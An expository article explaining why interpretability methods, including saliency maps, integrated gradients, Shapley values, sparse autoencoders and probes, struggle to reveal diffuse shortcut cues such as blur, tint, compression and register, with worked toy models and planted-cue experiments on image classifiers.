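# Why interpretability methods struggle with diffuse cues such as texture, style and register

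## Local cues, diffuse cues and the tools that look for them

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, partly to check whether a model gives right answers for acceptable reasons. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to detect a disease in X-rays, and most of the sick patients in its training data come from one ward. The classifier can learn to rely on a tag that the ward's technicians leave in the corner of each picture, or on a faint blur or tint that the ward's scanner adds to the whole picture. Either cue can determine the classifier's answer, but an inspector can circle only the tag, because the blur or tint is spread across the whole picture.

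The tag is a *localized cue*, which is information confined to a small part of the input, such as a watermark or a single word. The blur is a *diffuse cue*, which is information that is spread over much or all of the input, or is a property of the whole, so that no small part carries it. In this example both are also *shortcuts*, cues that predict the label in the training data but have no proper connection to the task.

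Real X-rays contain both local and diffuse cues. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was far more common in the images from Mount Sinai Hospital (34.2%) than in those from the National Institutes of Health (1.2%), so a network that could recognize the hospital could use it to help predict the diagnosis. A network trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. Part of its evidence was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view. But when the researchers divided the network's final map of each image into 49 subregions, an average of 35.7 of them identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Each subregion also draws on the image around it, so this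 figure somewhat overstates how local the evidence is. The network did not need the token, and differences in image processing or compression may have been enough.

### Three kinds of diffuse cue

Casual wording throughout a product review is a *cumulative cue*. Each contraction or slang word counts a little towards "casual", and a reader could score them one at a time and add up the scores. Linguists call this sort of variation *register*, the variety of language that fits a situation, such as formal, casual, legal or test-like. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (Yang and Carpuat, 2025) follows the linguist Douglas Biber in separating register from style, which in linguistics means the language habits of a person or group. Computer scientists tend to treat formality as style, though by this definition it is closer to register.

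A *whole-input statistic* is a property of many parts taken together, such as an image's texture or its frequency content (the balance between fine detail and broad shapes). No single pixel has a texture. Tint is another example, because one slightly yellow pixel is unremarkable and only the average over the picture reveals the tint. Whole-input statistics are not sharply separated from cumulative cues. Register, for instance, includes both slang, which can be scored word by word, and average sentence length, which cannot.

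In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) accidentally found a whole-input statistic. They trained a detector to tell genuine review photographs on a marketplace from AI-generated ones. On held-out images, it scored 0.9999 out of 1 on a measure of precision and recall. But the genuine photographs were in one compression format and the generated ones in another. When the researchers re-encoded the generated images in the same format as the genuine ones, the score fell to 0.7254.

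A diffuse cue can be recovered from many different parts of the input when it is a statistic, because any reasonable sample is enough to estimate one. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists generally believe to be almost impossible. The networks succeeded, even after the researchers divided each image into a three-by-three grid and removed any one cell. In most cases one ninth of the image worked almost as well as all of it. "No small part carries it" therefore means that the cue has no particular location, since many parts may each be sufficient while none is necessary.

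The remaining kind is an *absence cue*, where the evidence is that something is missing. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. One example uses photographs of skin lesions, where benign lesions often appear next to a coloured patch. A classifier can learn that the patch, a localized object, means benign. It can also learn that the absence of a patch, which has no location in the image, means malignant. Hesse and colleagues built a training set with a patch in every benign image and none in the malignant ones, and penalized the model for using the patch as evidence of a benign lesion. The model then classified 88% of malignant lesions correctly, but only 17% once the researchers pasted patches next to them.

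Some researchers draw the line between local and diffuse cues differently. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe a blur over the background of an image as spatially localized, since they know which pixels they blurred. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) assigns an "effective region" to a blur around the edges, as it does to a watermark. Diffuseness is a matter of degree, and although such a blur has a boundary, it counts as diffuse here because it covers too much of the picture for its location to identify it.

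### When a model relies on a cue

A model *relies* on a cue if changing only that cue changes its output. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, give the example of software that screens résumés. An outsider can see that a résumé mentions gender, but must test the software to learn whether the score depends on it. Adebayo and colleagues measured reliance using images that lacked a cue and that the model had not assigned to the class associated with that cue in training. They added the cue and counted how often the model switched to that class. They treated models above 0.85 on this "spurious score" as reliant and models below 0.1 as normal.

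Showing that a model relies on a cue is a stronger finding than showing that the cue correlates with a label in the training data. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled for whether one follows from or contradicts the other, the word "never" is associated with contradiction at an odds ratio of 2.86. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out in *UNMASK* that such a correlation alone does not show what a model trained on the data has learned. They had a language model edit such cues out of the sentences while keeping the meaning, then checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. Of ten candidate cues, the language model BERT relied on nine and the related model RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa did not rely on the cues for contradiction that BERT used.

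Saying that a model uses a cue is also a stronger claim than saying that the information is present inside it. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a named property from a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute. If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable, but as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, it may be left over from earlier processing and no longer used. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision model trained to count objects. In the last layers, probes read the count from the activations at the objects' positions with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count left the model's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the replacement did change the answer, although probes there read the count poorly. *Decodability is Not Causality*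 (2026) reports that removing the features a probe shared with the model changed the output much more than removing features that only the probe used.

Gichoya and colleagues showed that information about race is available throughout a chest X-ray, but not that a network trained for diagnosis uses it. Zech and colleagues have stronger evidence that networks use information about the hospital, because they varied how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. When pneumonia was equally common in the training images from both hospitals, their network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and 0.732 on images from a third. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the first score rose to 0.899 and the second fell to 0.641. One would expect this pattern if the networks recognized the hospital and based the diagnosis on it, though it does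 not show which trace of the hospital they used.

Testing for reliance is harder with a diffuse cue. An experimenter can erase a tag from an image without changing any other pixel, but changing the image's compression history requires re-encoding the whole file, and making a review formal requires rewriting all of it. Such a change may damage something else the model relies on. Kuturin and colleagues checked for this by running the same re-encoded images through five public detectors. Those detectors' scores moved by at most 0.07, so the re-encoding itself evidently did not ruin the score of the team's own detector.

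### What the two families of tools return

An *attribution method* scores each part of the input by how much it contributes to the output. The parts are pixels or regions in an image, and words or pieces of words (tokens) in a text. Some methods compute the scores from gradients and others by covering up one part after another, but all return one number per part. A *saliency map* shows the scores as colours over an image.

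People looking for a shortcut with saliency maps usually check whether the bright areas fall on something irrelevant, such as the tag. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) observes that most such analyses proceed image by image, without statistical tests over the dataset. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds that a shortcut may change position between images, and that the map for any given image may not reveal it. These difficulties arise even for cues that have a location.

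Saliency maps pose a further problem when the cue is a tint or a blur, because their bright areas direct attention to objects. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw saliency maps mentioned legs, tails and outlines more often when they explained a classifier's behaviour, while participants without the maps were more likely to mention colour and background. The study suggests supplementing the maps with descriptions of the whole image, such as its contrast or brightness.

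The way researchers draw a heatmap can also hide broad evidence. In the study by Zech and colleagues, so many subregions pointed to the correct hospital that the researchers subtracted the average to bring out the strongest regions in heatmaps of individual X-rays. The resulting heatmaps highlight the metal token but leave out whatever the subregions had in common.

A *feature method* works on the activations instead and returns internal features, which are patterns of activation that ideally correspond to something a person can name. One type uses *concept vectors*. The user must first think of a concept, such as stripes, and collect examples of it. The method then finds a direction in the activations that separates these examples from other inputs, and measures how strongly a given output depends on that direction.

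A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not require this. It is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. People or language models label the features by looking at the inputs that activate them, and the investigator searches the labels for anything that should not matter to the task. Fel and colleagues automated the search on chest X-rays in which a drain, the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, revealed the diagnosis. They kept the 120 of an SAE's 12,288 features that best separated X-rays with the condition from those without, and asked a language model how spurious each one looked. The features it flagged included drains, electrode leads, text burned into the image and a strip along the border.

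All of these appear at a particular location in the image. The X-rays may not have contained a diffuse shortcut, but a procedure that labels a feature by what it highlights is likely to work best for features that highlight something specific.

After finding a suspicious feature, an investigator still has to switch it off and see what changes to learn whether the model relies on it. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this by using a probe for the spurious signal to pick out the relevant SAE features, setting them to zero, and checking whether a classifier does better on data where the signal no longer helps. This test also requires someone to name the signal in advance.

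### A weak and a strong form of the claim

The claim that these tools miss diffuse cues has a weak and a strong form. In the *weak form*, the tools show a diffuse cue less clearly than a localized cue that the model relies on equally. In the *strong form*, they cannot show a diffuse cue at all, so finding none is no evidence that the model doesn't use one. The weak form specifies equal reliance because a faint response to a blur is correct if the model depends heavily on a tag and hardly at all on the blur.

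Kuturin and colleagues provide some evidence on both forms. After repairing their detector, they tested seventeen kinds of saliency map on 200 photographs with one AI-edited region and on 60 images that were AI-generated throughout, where they describe the evidence as "spread over the frame". A map passed if removing the regions it highlighted changed the detector's score more than removing random regions did. Twelve kinds passed on the edited photographs and eight on the generated images. The difference fits the weak form, although the smaller number of generated images may account for part of it. The eight kinds that passed on the generated images count against the strong form.

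Finding the pixels that matter to a model is easier than identifying the cue it relies on. If a model relies on a tint, an evenly bright saliency map could be accurate, but an inspector would still learn little from it, since a blur or a change of compression might produce much the same map.

Whether a tool finds an absence cue depends on how someone applies it. An ordinary saliency map for "malignant", drawn on an image without a coloured patch, cannot mark the missing patch. Hesse and colleagues instead computed the map for "malignant" on a benign image that contained the patch, and the patch received a negative score. This small change reveals the cue, provided that the investigator has an image that contains the missing object.

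### Spread over the input and spread inside the model

A cue that is diffuse in the input can be localized inside the model. For example, the number of objects in a picture depends on the whole picture, but in Huang and Chang's counting model, a single summary position held the count by the middle layers. In the final layers, replacing the activations at that position was enough to change the answer.

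Chest drains show the reverse. A drain is a narrow tube, but when Fel and colleagues trained their classifier not to rely on it, penalizing eight directions in the activations worked better than penalizing one. They suggest this is because drains vary in side, course and position, or because the language model had picked up other cues along with the drain.

Attribution methods score the input, so they have trouble with a cue that covers the input, no matter how compactly the model stores it. Feature methods depend instead on how the model stores the cue. A tint stored along one direction could in principle appear as a single clear feature, while a tag stored along many directions could be split across many features.

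## What attribution scores do with a cue spread over the whole input

Attribution methods calculate their scores with fixed formulas, so we can work out exactly how they score a diffuse cue in a model small enough that we know what it relies on.

### How the methods calculate their scores

Let f(x) be a model's score for some class, where the input x has n parts, x₁ to xₙ, such as pixel values. The cheapest method, *gradient times input*, multiplies each part by the slope of the output with respect to that part:

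xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The slope describes only what happens very close to the input. A network's output often rises and then levels off, and where it is level the slope is zero, even for a part of the input that mattered a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model with a single input, whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs. At an input of 2 the score is zero, although the output is higher than it was at an input of 0.

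Their alternative, *integrated gradients*, compares the input with a *baseline* b, an input meant to contain no evidence, such as a black image. It moves from b to x in a straight line and accumulates the slopes along the way:

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

In practice a program adds up the slopes at some 20 to 300 points on the line.

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who produced it. To compute them for a model, start from the baseline, put the real parts back one at a time, and record how much the output changes when part i goes in. The score is the average over all n! possible orders:

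φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P and i) − v(P)]

Here P is the set of parts that come before i in a given order, and v(P) is the model's output when only those parts have their real values. Calculating the scores exactly requires 2ⁿ such outputs, so *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced ways to estimate them, under the name SHAP. *Occlusion* is much simpler. It replaces one part with its baseline value, leaves the rest unchanged, and takes the drop in output as that part's score.

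Integrated gradients and Shapley values both have a property called *completeness*, which means that the scores add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(b)

Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that gradient times input scores add up to the change in the model's output only for linear models. They illustrate the difference between methods with the model f = x₁x₂, where both inputs are 1 and both baseline values are 0. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give each input 1/2. Gradient times input gives each input 1, so the scores total 2 even though the output rose by only 1.

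If the model is linear, so that f = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and the methods use the same baseline b, they all give part i the score wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ).

### Many small contributions

Suppose a classifier scores a 201-token product review by adding up a contribution from each token. The word "refund" adds 1.0. The other 200 tokens are casual in register, and each adds 0.02. Together they add 200 × 0.02 = 4.0 of the total 5.0, so register supplies 80% of the score. Because the model is linear, every method above gives "refund" an attribution of 1.0 and each of the other tokens 0.02.

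These scores are all correct. But "refund" scores 50 times higher than any other token, and the ten highest-scoring tokens together account for only 1.18 of the 5.0 total, less than a quarter. Most readers of a top-ten list would conclude that the classifier relies on the word "refund".

A coloured map of the same scores could give either impression, depending on the colour scale. If the highest score is shown at full strength, the casual tokens are shown at 2% of full strength and look blank. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) instead caps the scores in its maps at the 99th percentile, so that a few extreme values do not dominate. For this review, the cap would be 0.02, because 200 of the 201 scores have that value, and "refund" would appear in the same strong colour as the rest of the text.

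Real classifiers are sometimes nearly this simple. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) tested five methods on a very shallow network that classified text by sentiment. The methods agreed almost completely, which indicates that each word contributed more or less independently of its context. Large language models are far from linear, but dilution does not require linearity. Completeness fixes the sum of the scores, so the more tokens share a contribution, the less each one gets.

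### Pixels or waves

A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 values. A linear model could respond to one pattern of evenly spaced stripes, a cosine wave running across the image. The stripes cover the whole image but form a single pattern.

One can describe the image by its pixel values x or by its *frequency coefficients* c, which record how much of each of 50,176 waves it contains. The matrix U, whose rows are the waves, converts pixel values into coefficients, with c = Ux. The rows are *orthonormal*, meaning each has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, so UᵀU is the identity and x = Uᵀc.

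Let g be the list of slopes of the output with respect to the pixels, and h the list of slopes with respect to the coefficients. By the chain rule,

hⱼ = Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(∂xᵢ/∂cⱼ) = Σᵢ Uⱼᵢ gᵢ

or h = Ug for short. The gradient-times-input scores of the coefficients then add up to

c·h = (Ux)·(Ug) = x·(UᵀUg) = x·g

which is the total for the pixels. Changing the description leaves the total alone and changes only how the method divides it.

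The model that depends only on wave k is f = a × cₖ, where a is a constant. Its slope is a for coefficient k and zero for every other coefficient, so coefficient k gets the total score. In pixels, the score of pixel i is a × Uₖᵢ × xᵢ. If the image contains only this wave, then xᵢ = cₖUₖᵢ, and the pixel's share of the total is the square of Uₖᵢ. Because the wave has length 1, Uₖᵢ is √(2/50,176) times a cosine, so no pixel's share can exceed 2/50,176, or about 0.004%.

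The map is more misleading for an ordinary photograph. Each score is still multiplied by the pixel's brightness, so a bright object gets stripes of large positive and negative scores, even if they cancel out and the object contributes nothing. A viewer could easily mistake these stripes for evidence that the model recognizes the object. Ancona and colleagues note that multiplying by the input often makes maps sharper, but that it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the image itself.

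Whether a cue looks diffuse in an attribution map depends partly on the units in which the investigator describes the input. If a model reads a single pixel, a pixel map puts all the credit in one place, but a frequency map scatters it over thousands of coefficients. Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision*, score wavelets, short ripples that have both a position and a scale, so that a map can separate fine fur from the outline of an ear. This works for cues that are a matter of frequency, but it is harder to apply to text because no ready-made transform turns a list of tokens into a list of registers.

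### A property of neighbouring values

Changing units helped because the wave was a weighted sum of pixels. Many statistics are not. Arrange n values in a ring, each of them either +1 or −1, and let the model's output be the mean product of neighbours:

f = (1/n) × (x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + xₙx₁)

Each pair of neighbours contributes +1 if the two values match and −1 if they differ, so the model measures smoothness, a very simple kind of texture. The output is 1 if all the values are +1, and −1 if n is even and the values alternate between +1 and −1.

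The slope with respect to xᵢ is the sum of its two neighbours divided by n, so gradient times input gives every position 2/n in the smooth pattern and −2/n in the alternating one. Integrated gradients and Shapley values, with a baseline of zeros, split each product equally between its two factors and give every position 1/n or −1/n. Each method therefore produces flat maps that differ between the two patterns only in sign. That sign matches the sign of the output, which the investigator already knew, and many published maps remove it by plotting absolute values.

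A flat map does not show which cue a model uses, because different kinds of model can produce the same one. Suppose a second model outputs the mean of the values and so measures brightness. With the same baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values also give every position 1/n when all the values are +1, so the two models have identical maps. If every value then changes to −1, the smoothness model's output stays at 1 and the brightness model's output falls to −1. Even with a flawless map of the original input, an investigator could not have predicted which would happen.

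Inputs that mix the two patterns are more helpful. If half the ring is smooth and half alternates, the smoothness model's scores are positive in one half and negative in the other, except where the halves meet. An investigator who compared the halves might guess the rule, which is evidence against the strong form of the claim about attribution. But the investigator still has to make that guess, and a tint or a compression format usually covers the entire image, so there is nothing to compare.

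Attribution methods can also score groups of parts. Sarpong and Commey describe the Shapley-Taylor index, which can assign credit to pairs. For the smoothness model, it would assign all the credit to pairs of neighbours, which is very close to the right answer. However, there are too many candidate groups to score easily, since 50,176 pixels form about 1.26 billion pairs and realistic textures involve larger groups. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues said their work on integrated gradients had not addressed interactions between parts of the input or the logic a network applies to them.

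### Markers that can replace one another

Now suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a text contains at least 5 of 40 markers of casual style, such as particular contractions and slang words, and 0 otherwise. The input text contains all 40.

Occlusion gives each of the 40 markers a score of zero, because the output stays the same when the other 39 remain. An editor could remove as many as 35 without changing it. Removing a grid cell similarly had little effect on the X-ray networks of Gichoya and colleagues.

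Shapley values avoid this failure. When the markers are added back in random order, the output jumps from 0 to 1 when the fifth is added. Each marker is equally likely to be the fifth, so each gets 1/40. Integrated gradients need a smoothed version of the rule, because a sudden jump has no slope, but they also treat interchangeable parts alike and give each marker 1/40.

Unfortunately, very different rules lead to the same Shapley values:

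| Rule for the output | Effect of removing one marker | Shapley value of each marker |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 40 markers adds 1/40 | 1/40 | 1/40 |
| Any 5 markers are enough | 0 | 1/40 |
| All 40 markers are necessary | 1 | 1/40 |

The classifier's answer changes after one edit under the last rule and after 36 under the middle rule. Removing one marker distinguishes the three rules from each other, but it doesn't distinguish "any 5 are enough" from a model that ignores the markers.

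Ancona and colleagues saw a milder version of this in a network that recognized handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, integrated gradients highlighted the empty space in the middle and occlusion did not. They then deleted pixels in order of score. The pixels that occlusion ranked highest had more effect at first, but after about 20 deletions those chosen by integrated gradients had more, probably because the pixels in the middle matter little individually but a lot together.

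They also proved that, unless the model behaves linearly, none of the methods they studied can predict the effect of removing groups of every size by adding up the scores of their parts. One number per part is not enough to record how the parts interact.

### What the baseline hides

All of these methods except plain gradients compare the input with something, and the choice of comparison affects which cues can appear in the scores. Integrated gradients multiply by xᵢ − bᵢ, so a part that equals its baseline value always scores zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a patient with a fatal blood sugar of 0. If the baseline is also 0, blood sugar gets a score of zero for the model's prediction of high risk. A black baseline likewise gives the black parts of a killer whale a score of zero. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution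 Methods* (2021) describes this as a bias towards white pixels, which lie up to 255 units away from a black baseline.

A poor baseline can hide a diffuse cue completely, whereas it usually hides only some pixels of a localized one. The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), the model's output on the input minus its output on the baseline, so whatever the input and baseline have in common drops out.

A model that outputs the average brightness of a photograph is linear, so each pixel's attribution score is (xᵢ − bᵢ)/n, where xᵢ is the pixel's brightness, bᵢ is the baseline's brightness at that pixel, and n is the number of pixels. With a black baseline, the map is a faint copy of the photograph, in which the brightest objects stand out. With a blurred copy as the baseline, the scores add up to roughly zero, because blurring preserves average brightness. The map then shows where the photograph differs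 from its blurred copy, which is mostly at edges and in fine detail. A reader would not guess from either map that the model computes average brightness.

Both *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* and *GANMEX* (2020) warn that blurred baselines favour fine detail. This can help when a model relies on texture, since blurring removes the texture and the total attribution then includes its contribution. But a blurred baseline is a bad choice if the model relies on blur, because blurring an already blurred image changes very little.

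The usual baselines for text have similar gaps. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend replacing every token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, with zeros. Other methods replace the token with a mask. Both baselines have as many positions as the original text, so if a model relies on length by using the number of positions, the scores cannot show it. Masking a single word also leaves a casual text casual, so it measures only what that word adds to the register of the rest. Sarpong and Commey mention a paraphrase as another possible reference. A formal paraphrase of a casual review would isolate register quite well, but its words do not match the original words one by one, so it is unclear how to divide the difference among the words.

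Some methods average over many baselines drawn from the training data. This prevents any one colour from disappearing, but it compares each input with what is typical. In a linear model, if 90% of the sampled texts are casual, the scores for a casual text include only 10% of the effect of its register. A cue may therefore look weak only because it is common in the data.

Researchers also can't easily test which baseline is right. A standard test, *deletion*, replaces the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how quickly the output falls, but the replacement values are themselves a baseline. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, applied this test to more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images, and the ranking of the methods changed with the baseline. They proved that the ranking can change even for linear models. If deletion sets pixels to zero, then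 gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion are among the optimal methods. If it adds random noise, the optimal methods are ones based on the plain gradient.

Picard and colleagues wanted a baseline that removes information but still resembles the images the model was trained on. None of the existing baselines they tested did both, so they proposed generating one from the model itself. They also found that, for most of the baselines they checked, the model confidently assigned a class to images made up entirely of the baseline. This is a particular problem for diffuse cues because noise and flat colour have their own texture and frequency content, so replacing part of an image may add one whole-input statistic while removing another.

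### "Where" and "what"

The smoothness example suggests that a correct map can be useless to the person reading it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested how useful maps are in practice. They asked 1,150 people, recruited online, to learn to predict an image classifier's answers, right or wrong. In each of three rounds, a participant studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images.

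While they studied, some participants also saw attribution maps from one of six methods. Others saw no maps, and a control group saw maps of whatever was visually striking in the image, calculated without the classifier. Nobody saw maps during the tests, so a map could help only by teaching people a rule they could apply to new images. The researchers scored each method by dividing its participants' accuracy by that of people without maps, so a score of 1 means no benefit.

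Each of the three tasks had about 240 participants after screening. In the first, a classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The second involved leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. In the third, a standard classifier had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, and the researchers chose the images so that half of its answers were wrong.

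| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM (uses a coarse late layer) | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

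For the huskies and wolves, people who had studied Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad maps predicted the classifier's answers significantly better than people without maps. By the last round, the Grad-CAM group predicted 84.1% of the answers correctly, compared with 62.9% for the group without maps. For the leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave a smaller but significant benefit. For the foxes, no method helped.

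Colin and colleagues considered three explanations for the failure on foxes, and only one fit the results. The maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, and for the foxes they looked very alike under every method. The other two explanations were that the maps were less faithful to the classifier or too complicated. Scores on the deletion test did not show lower faithfulness, and a measure of complexity based on file compression did not explain the difference.

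According to the thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), attribution maps show which parts of an input a model relies on, but not what it responds to in those parts. If a map highlights an animal's ears, for instance, the viewer still does not know whether the classifier responds to pointed ears or to narrow ones. The thesis gives this limitation as the reason for turning from attribution to methods that extract concepts from a network's activations.

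This explanation is plausible but not established, because it rests on a correlation across three tasks that also differ in other ways. The study did not include a texture or tint that covered the whole image, but it suggests that a cue's size does not stop people from identifying it. Snow can fill most of a photograph, yet people can identify it as the cue from a map that highlights everything except the animal, because they can see the snow and have a word for it. A whole-input statistic is more like the foxes, since the relevant locations are the same for both classes and only their properties differ.

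The plain gradient was among the least useful methods for the background but among the most useful for the leaves, where the classifier used veins and margins. Colin and colleagues suspect that gradients break a large region into scattered specks, so broad evidence looks like noise. If so, some of the trouble with diffuse cues comes from particular methods, and SmoothGrad or a coarser method would reduce it.

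### Adding up the scores

Defenders of attribution can reply that investigators can add scores together instead of reading them one at a time. In the review example, the scores of the casual tokens total 4.0, against 1.0 for "refund", which shows that register matters more. Completeness justifies the addition. Sundararajan and colleagues added up scores in a similar way for a network that predicts whether a molecule will be active against a given target. In one molecule, pairs of atoms joined by a bond accounted for 46% of the prediction and all other pairs for −3%.

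Adding up the scores also reduces the relative noise. If each score has an independent random error of about 0.02, no single casual token's score can be distinguished from zero, but the error in the sum of 200 such scores is about 0.28, which is small next to 4.0.

However, the investigator has to add the scores in the right way. XRAI, a method that Sarpong and Commey describe, sums integrated gradients over regions of an image and then divides by the area of each region. Dividing by the number of tokens in the same way would bring the score for the casual tokens back down to 0.02 and rank "refund" first again. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022) report that many common tools summarize a model by averaging the absolute values of the scores over the training data. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents random errors from cancelling, so a token with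 no effect can appear to have a small one.

Averages over a large collection of texts can bring out register for another reason. Suppose "refund" contributes 1 to the score of each review it appears in, but appears in only one review in a hundred. Its average contribution per review is 0.01. A contraction that contributes 0.02 each time and appears twice in every review averages 0.04, so it ranks higher. The investigator still has to notice that the contractions, slang words and sentence fragments near the top of the list belong together, but has a fair chance of doing so when reading it.

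None of this helps with the smoothness model. Its scores for the smooth pattern sum to 1, which is just the model's output. Averaging over equal numbers of smooth and alternating patterns gives every position a score of zero, because the positive and negative scores cancel. To recover the rule, the investigator would have to sort the inputs by smoothness before averaging, which requires having already thought of smoothness.

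## Tests with planted blur, hue and brightness cues in images

We know what the toy models above rely on because we wrote their formulas. Nobody can tell what a trained image classifier relies on from its weights, so researchers plant a cue. They add a blur, a tint or a watermark to the training images of one class, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and then check whether an interpretability tool reveals it.

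### Making sure that the model needs the cue

A model may ignore an added cue, even one that predicts the label perfectly, and use the rest of the image. In one earlier test, researchers placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that always matched the animal, and assumed that a correct map would highlight only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues found in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a model trained on those images could do well with the background alone, the animal alone or both, so a map that highlighted the dog could have been correct.

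Zhou and colleagues prevent this by scrambling the labels. In a task with two classes, each image keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the other label. The researchers then add the cue to every image whose new label is positive. A model that uses only the original content can expect an accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). If r is 0.5, that limit is 50%, so a model that scores well above 50% on new images must be using the cue. The probability of guessing at least 95% of 200 test images correctly is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

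The model can also learn that the absence of the cue means "negative". Zhou and colleagues therefore look at the region where the cue could appear, whether or not a given image contains it, and calculate the region's share of the attribution:

share = Σ |sᵢ| over the region ÷ Σ |sᵢ| over the whole image

Here sᵢ is the map's score for pixel i. They expect a share close to 100% for a region of any size, because nothing outside the region predicts the label.

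This expectation may be a little too strict. An accuracy above 95% shows that the rest of the image rarely changes the model's answer, but the rest of the image may still change the output used to calculate the map. It can also help the model read the cue. If the cue is a darkened centre, the unchanged edges show how bright the photograph was originally. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, call a part of the input a *suppressor* if it carries no information about the label by itself but helps a model interpret another part. An accurate map could assign some importance to suppressors. This is more likely to matter for brightness or hue than for a watermark, which a model can recognize without using its surroundings.

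### Five cues and five kinds of map

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species, chosen in pairs that a classifier often confused. They trained ResNet-34, a standard image network, from scratch to tell two species apart in photographs with one of five planted cues.

| Cue | Where it appears | From least to most visible |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Everywhere outside a central circle | Blur width of 2 to 10 pixels |
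| Brightness | A central circle, darkest in the middle | Brightness reduced by 0.1 to 0.3 (full range 1) |
| Hue | A vertical stripe | Hue shifted by 0.05 to 0.25 (full range 1) |
| Noise | A vertical stripe | 2% to 10% of pixels replaced with random colours |
| Watermark | Somewhere within a fixed rectangle | Font size of 7 to 15 pixels |

In the main experiment, the researchers trained 100 models on random labels, giving each model a randomly chosen cue and pair of species. Seventy models reached accuracy above 95%. The researchers drew maps for these with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, a version of SHAP, and LIME, which hides patches of the image and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs.

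None of the five methods consistently gave close to 100% of its attribution to the region containing the cue. SHAP did best, giving an average of 69% to regions that covered 40% of the image. Random scores would have given these regions 40%, so SHAP was slightly less than halfway between random and perfect. Its results also varied so much between cues that Zhou and colleagues would not trust it on a real dataset.

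The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark and outputs "negative" by default when there isn't one. LIME has an additional problem, since it works by hiding parts of the image and so cannot add a missing watermark.

Making blur, brightness or hue cues more obvious did not consistently improve any method's saliency maps, which suggests that low visibility is not the main difficulty. The researchers tested this by training 20 groups of five models. The models in each group had the same cue in the same region, at five levels of visibility. Only SHAP on watermarks showed a consistent trend, giving a larger share of its attribution to more visible watermarks. It therefore worked best on watermarks that an inspector would probably notice anyway.

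The maps also failed to reflect how much a model relied on its cue. As a model's accuracy rises during training on random labels, its reliance on the cue must rise too, but the region's share of attribution rose steadily only for SHAP on watermarks. In another experiment, the researchers raised r from 0.5 to 1, making the original photograph more useful. They calculated that, for a nearly perfect classifier, the region's Shapley value should make up at least 1.5 − r of the total, which is 70% when r is 0.8. SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values, but as r rose, its attribution to the region fell as expected only for watermarks.

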